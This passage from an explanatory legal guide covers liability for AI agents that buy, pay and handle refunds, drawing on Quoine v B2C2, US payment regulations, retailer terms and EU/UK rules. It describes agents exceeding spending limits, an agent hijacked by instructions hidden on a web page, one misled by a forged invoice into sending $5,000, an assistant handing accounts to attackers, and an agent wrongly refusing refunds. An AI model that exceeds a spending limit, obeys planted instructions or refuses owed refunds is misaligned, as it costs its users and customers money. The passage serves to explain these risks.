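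The rule fits badly when Ben's own agent orders 11 speakers, because it covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another party's program, and Ben made no error. A court could treat the agent's error as Ben's, or it could apply only the ordinary law of mistake. The shop can avoid much of this dispute by sending the order back for confirmation whenever the quantity is unusual.

### Quoine v B2C2

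The leading decision on mistakes in trades between programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that ran without anyone supervising individual trades. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but didn't update a program that needed them, so the exchange lost much of its supply of orders. The exchange's software then flagged two customers as no longer having enough collateral for their loans and bought ether on their accounts at any price available.

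The available offers came from B2C2, at about 10 bitcoin for each ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible, so it needed a legal reason to undo the trades. It argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and acted unfairly. Both arguments depend on what B2C2 knew or should have known, but no one at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded.

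In February 2020 the Court of Appeal decided by four to one that the programmer's knowledge counts. Because the programs were deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software and what he learned before the trades. B2C2's programmer had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for times when market data ran short. The majority found that he hadn't expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and hadn't meant to exploit such a mistake. It also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trade, and that Quoine had broken its contract.

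Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed sale will stand, while Mance's prevents an unearned gain that no person planned.

A 2005 Singapore case shows that a seller who wants to get out of sales made at a mistaken price needs to prove that the buyers knew about the mistake. The online shop Digilandmall listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The court released the shop from the sales because it found that the buyers knew. Those buyers were people, and their messages and searches helped to show what they knew.

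It is unclear how courts will apply *Quoine* to language models, which don't follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Suppose the shop lists the headphones at $1.20 because of a misplaced decimal point, and Ben's agent buys ten pairs while he is asleep. The model's developers have never heard of the shop. Under the majority's approach, perhaps nobody knew of the mistake, even if the agent's log contains the words "this looks like a pricing error". Under Mance's approach, the shop would probably win, because any reasonable buyer would have spotted the mistake. If Ben had told his agent to look for pricing errors, his own knowledge should be enough under either approach.

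The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, published a model law on automated contracts in 2024. It includes an optional rule close to Mance's position. Under that rule, a party can't rely on an action by the other party's automated system if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

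A shop's terms can reserve the right to cancel obvious pricing errors before dispatch, although consumer law may limit such a term. Quoine had published a document that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that the document wasn't part of its contract with B2C2. Price limits in the admission layer are more dependable because they prevent mispriced sales.

### When a buyer's agent spends too much

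Suppose Ben gives his shopping agent his card details and tells it to spend at most $130, and it buys headphones for $180. The shop received a valid card and Ben's name and address, and had no way to know about the limit, so it can probably hold him to the sale. If the agent had shown the shop a signed mandate limited to other products, the shop would have known that Ben hadn't permitted the order and would have a much weaker case. Ben would also weaken his own position by keeping the headphones, because a person who learns of an unauthorized purchase can approve it by keeping the benefit.

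Whether Ben can recover the money from his bank is a separate question. In the United States, the answer depends on how he paid.

| Payment | If Ben's own agent overspends | If a thief uses the details |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card (Regulation E) | Ben probably pays, unless he had already told the bank that the agent's authority had ended | Ben pays up to $50 if he reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and more if he waits |
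| Consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | Ben pays if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | Ben pays at most $50 |
| Business bank transfer (UCC Article 4A) | The business pays if it authorized the transfer, or if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure | Often the business too, if the bank followed that procedure |

The official commentary on Regulation E covers almost the same situation between people. If a consumer gives a card to a relative or coworker who then spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until the bank is notified that the permission has ended. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI agent isn't a person. A bank could argue that Ben gave his card to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is Ben's tool and he made the payment himself. He probably loses under either argument.

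The case is harder if a stranger hijacks the agent with an instruction hidden on a web page. This looks like theft, because Ben didn't want the purchase and received nothing from it. But the stranger never held the card, and the payment came from software that Ben had authorized to use it. The regulations predate such attacks and don't address them directly.

Ben can also dispute a credit card charge for goods that he didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, no matter who placed the order. That won't help him if the shop sent the $180 headphones his agent ordered.

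Article 4A is the harshest of these rules for a business whose own agent makes payments. A forged invoice might persuade the headphone shop's agent to send $5,000 to a criminal. If the agent uses the shop's bank credentials and completes the bank's security procedure correctly, the bank can normally charge the payment to the shop's account. A business can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who had got into its systems or obtained the means to send the order from a source it controlled. That is very hard to prove when the agent used the shop's own credentials. The shop's main protection is therefore to check the agent's authority before the order reaches the bank.

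Sellers can also lose money on consumer purchases that the buyer did authorize. If Ben tells his bank that he never approved the order, the bank may reverse the payment through the card network. Under the networks' rules, the seller usually bears the loss on a fraudulent online payment unless the buyer passed an extra identity check. Suppose the headphone shop loses such a dispute over a $120 pair, doesn't get the headphones back and pays a $15 fee. It loses the $70 it paid for them plus the fee, or $85, which is the profit on 1.7 ordinary sales. If the shop has stored the mandate and a delivery record, it can show them to the bank.

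### Retailers' terms, banks' terms and American Express

Some retailers have begun to address purchases by AI agents in their terms. Target treats a purchase by an agent that the customer has authorized as the customer's own, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intended. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred "buy-for-me" agents and other bots that place orders without human review, unless eBay permits them.

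Under Target's terms, the sale stands and the customer is responsible for the agent's mistake. eBay's approach blocks some bad orders along with good ones, and it works only if eBay can recognize an agent that behaves like a person in a browser. Neither company's terms can take away a cardholder's rights under the federal rules. A bank isn't a party to the retailer's terms, so it can still reverse a payment that the retailer considers final.

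Banks' account agreements commonly treat anyone to whom a customer gives a password or card as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise, which is consistent with Regulation E. Deleting an agent's app may not end its permission, so a customer who stops trusting the agent should tell the bank and cancel the payment token.

In 2026 American Express went further than the law requires by announcing that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of AI agents registered with it. That could make people more willing to delegate, and it gives American Express a reason to be strict about which agents it registers. But someone will have to define an error. An agent that pays $180 when its limit is $130 has clearly made one, but an agent that picks uncomfortable headphones within the limit may not have. A seller should also ask whether American Express absorbs the refund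 or takes it back from the seller.

### European and British rules in 2026

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents and consumer law in March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This is consistent with the ruling against Air Canada. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software vendor, although it may be able to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

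In the EU, consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their website or app. If Ben lived in Dublin, he could return the wrong headphones his agent bought without arguing about the agent's authority. The seller would have to refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and Ben would usually pay to send them back. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, where an agent's mistakes can be expensive.

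Easy returns may encourage agents to order several products and send most of them back. A seller can't refuse a valid withdrawal just because software made the choice. But the seller's admission layer should confirm that the request comes from the buyer or someone acting for the buyer, and that the refund hasn't already been issued.

The EU has also updated its product liability rules, which member countries must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The rules treat software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim against the manufacturer for injury, damaged property or destroyed data. They don't cover a customer whose only loss is paying too much. A shop that loses money on bad refunds can't use them either, because they protect only individuals.

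### What case reports leave out

Meta's notice lists 20,225 affected people but not how many people the assistant helped, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. About 1% of recoveries went to attackers if the assistant handled 2 million in those six weeks, or about 0.1% if it handled 20 million. The missing email check was a serious fault in either case, but a business deciding whether to use such an assistant would want to know the actual rate.

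The people who report failures are also unusual. Robb reviews technology for an audience, Andrew works in the AI business, and Moffatt pursued a claim for a few hundred dollars. Most customers with a similar loss would probably complain once and give up. Mistakes in the customer's favor are even less likely to be reported, because someone who receives $120 instead of $20 has little reason to mention it. Many disputes end in a private settlement or a reversed card payment, without a published decision.

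Successful checks leave even fewer traces. If an admission layer denies a refund on someone else's order, the press doesn't report it. The public record therefore can't show how many losses such checks prevent or how many honest customers they turn away.

A shop can estimate its error rate from the random samples its employees review. If 300 randomly chosen refunds contain no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%.
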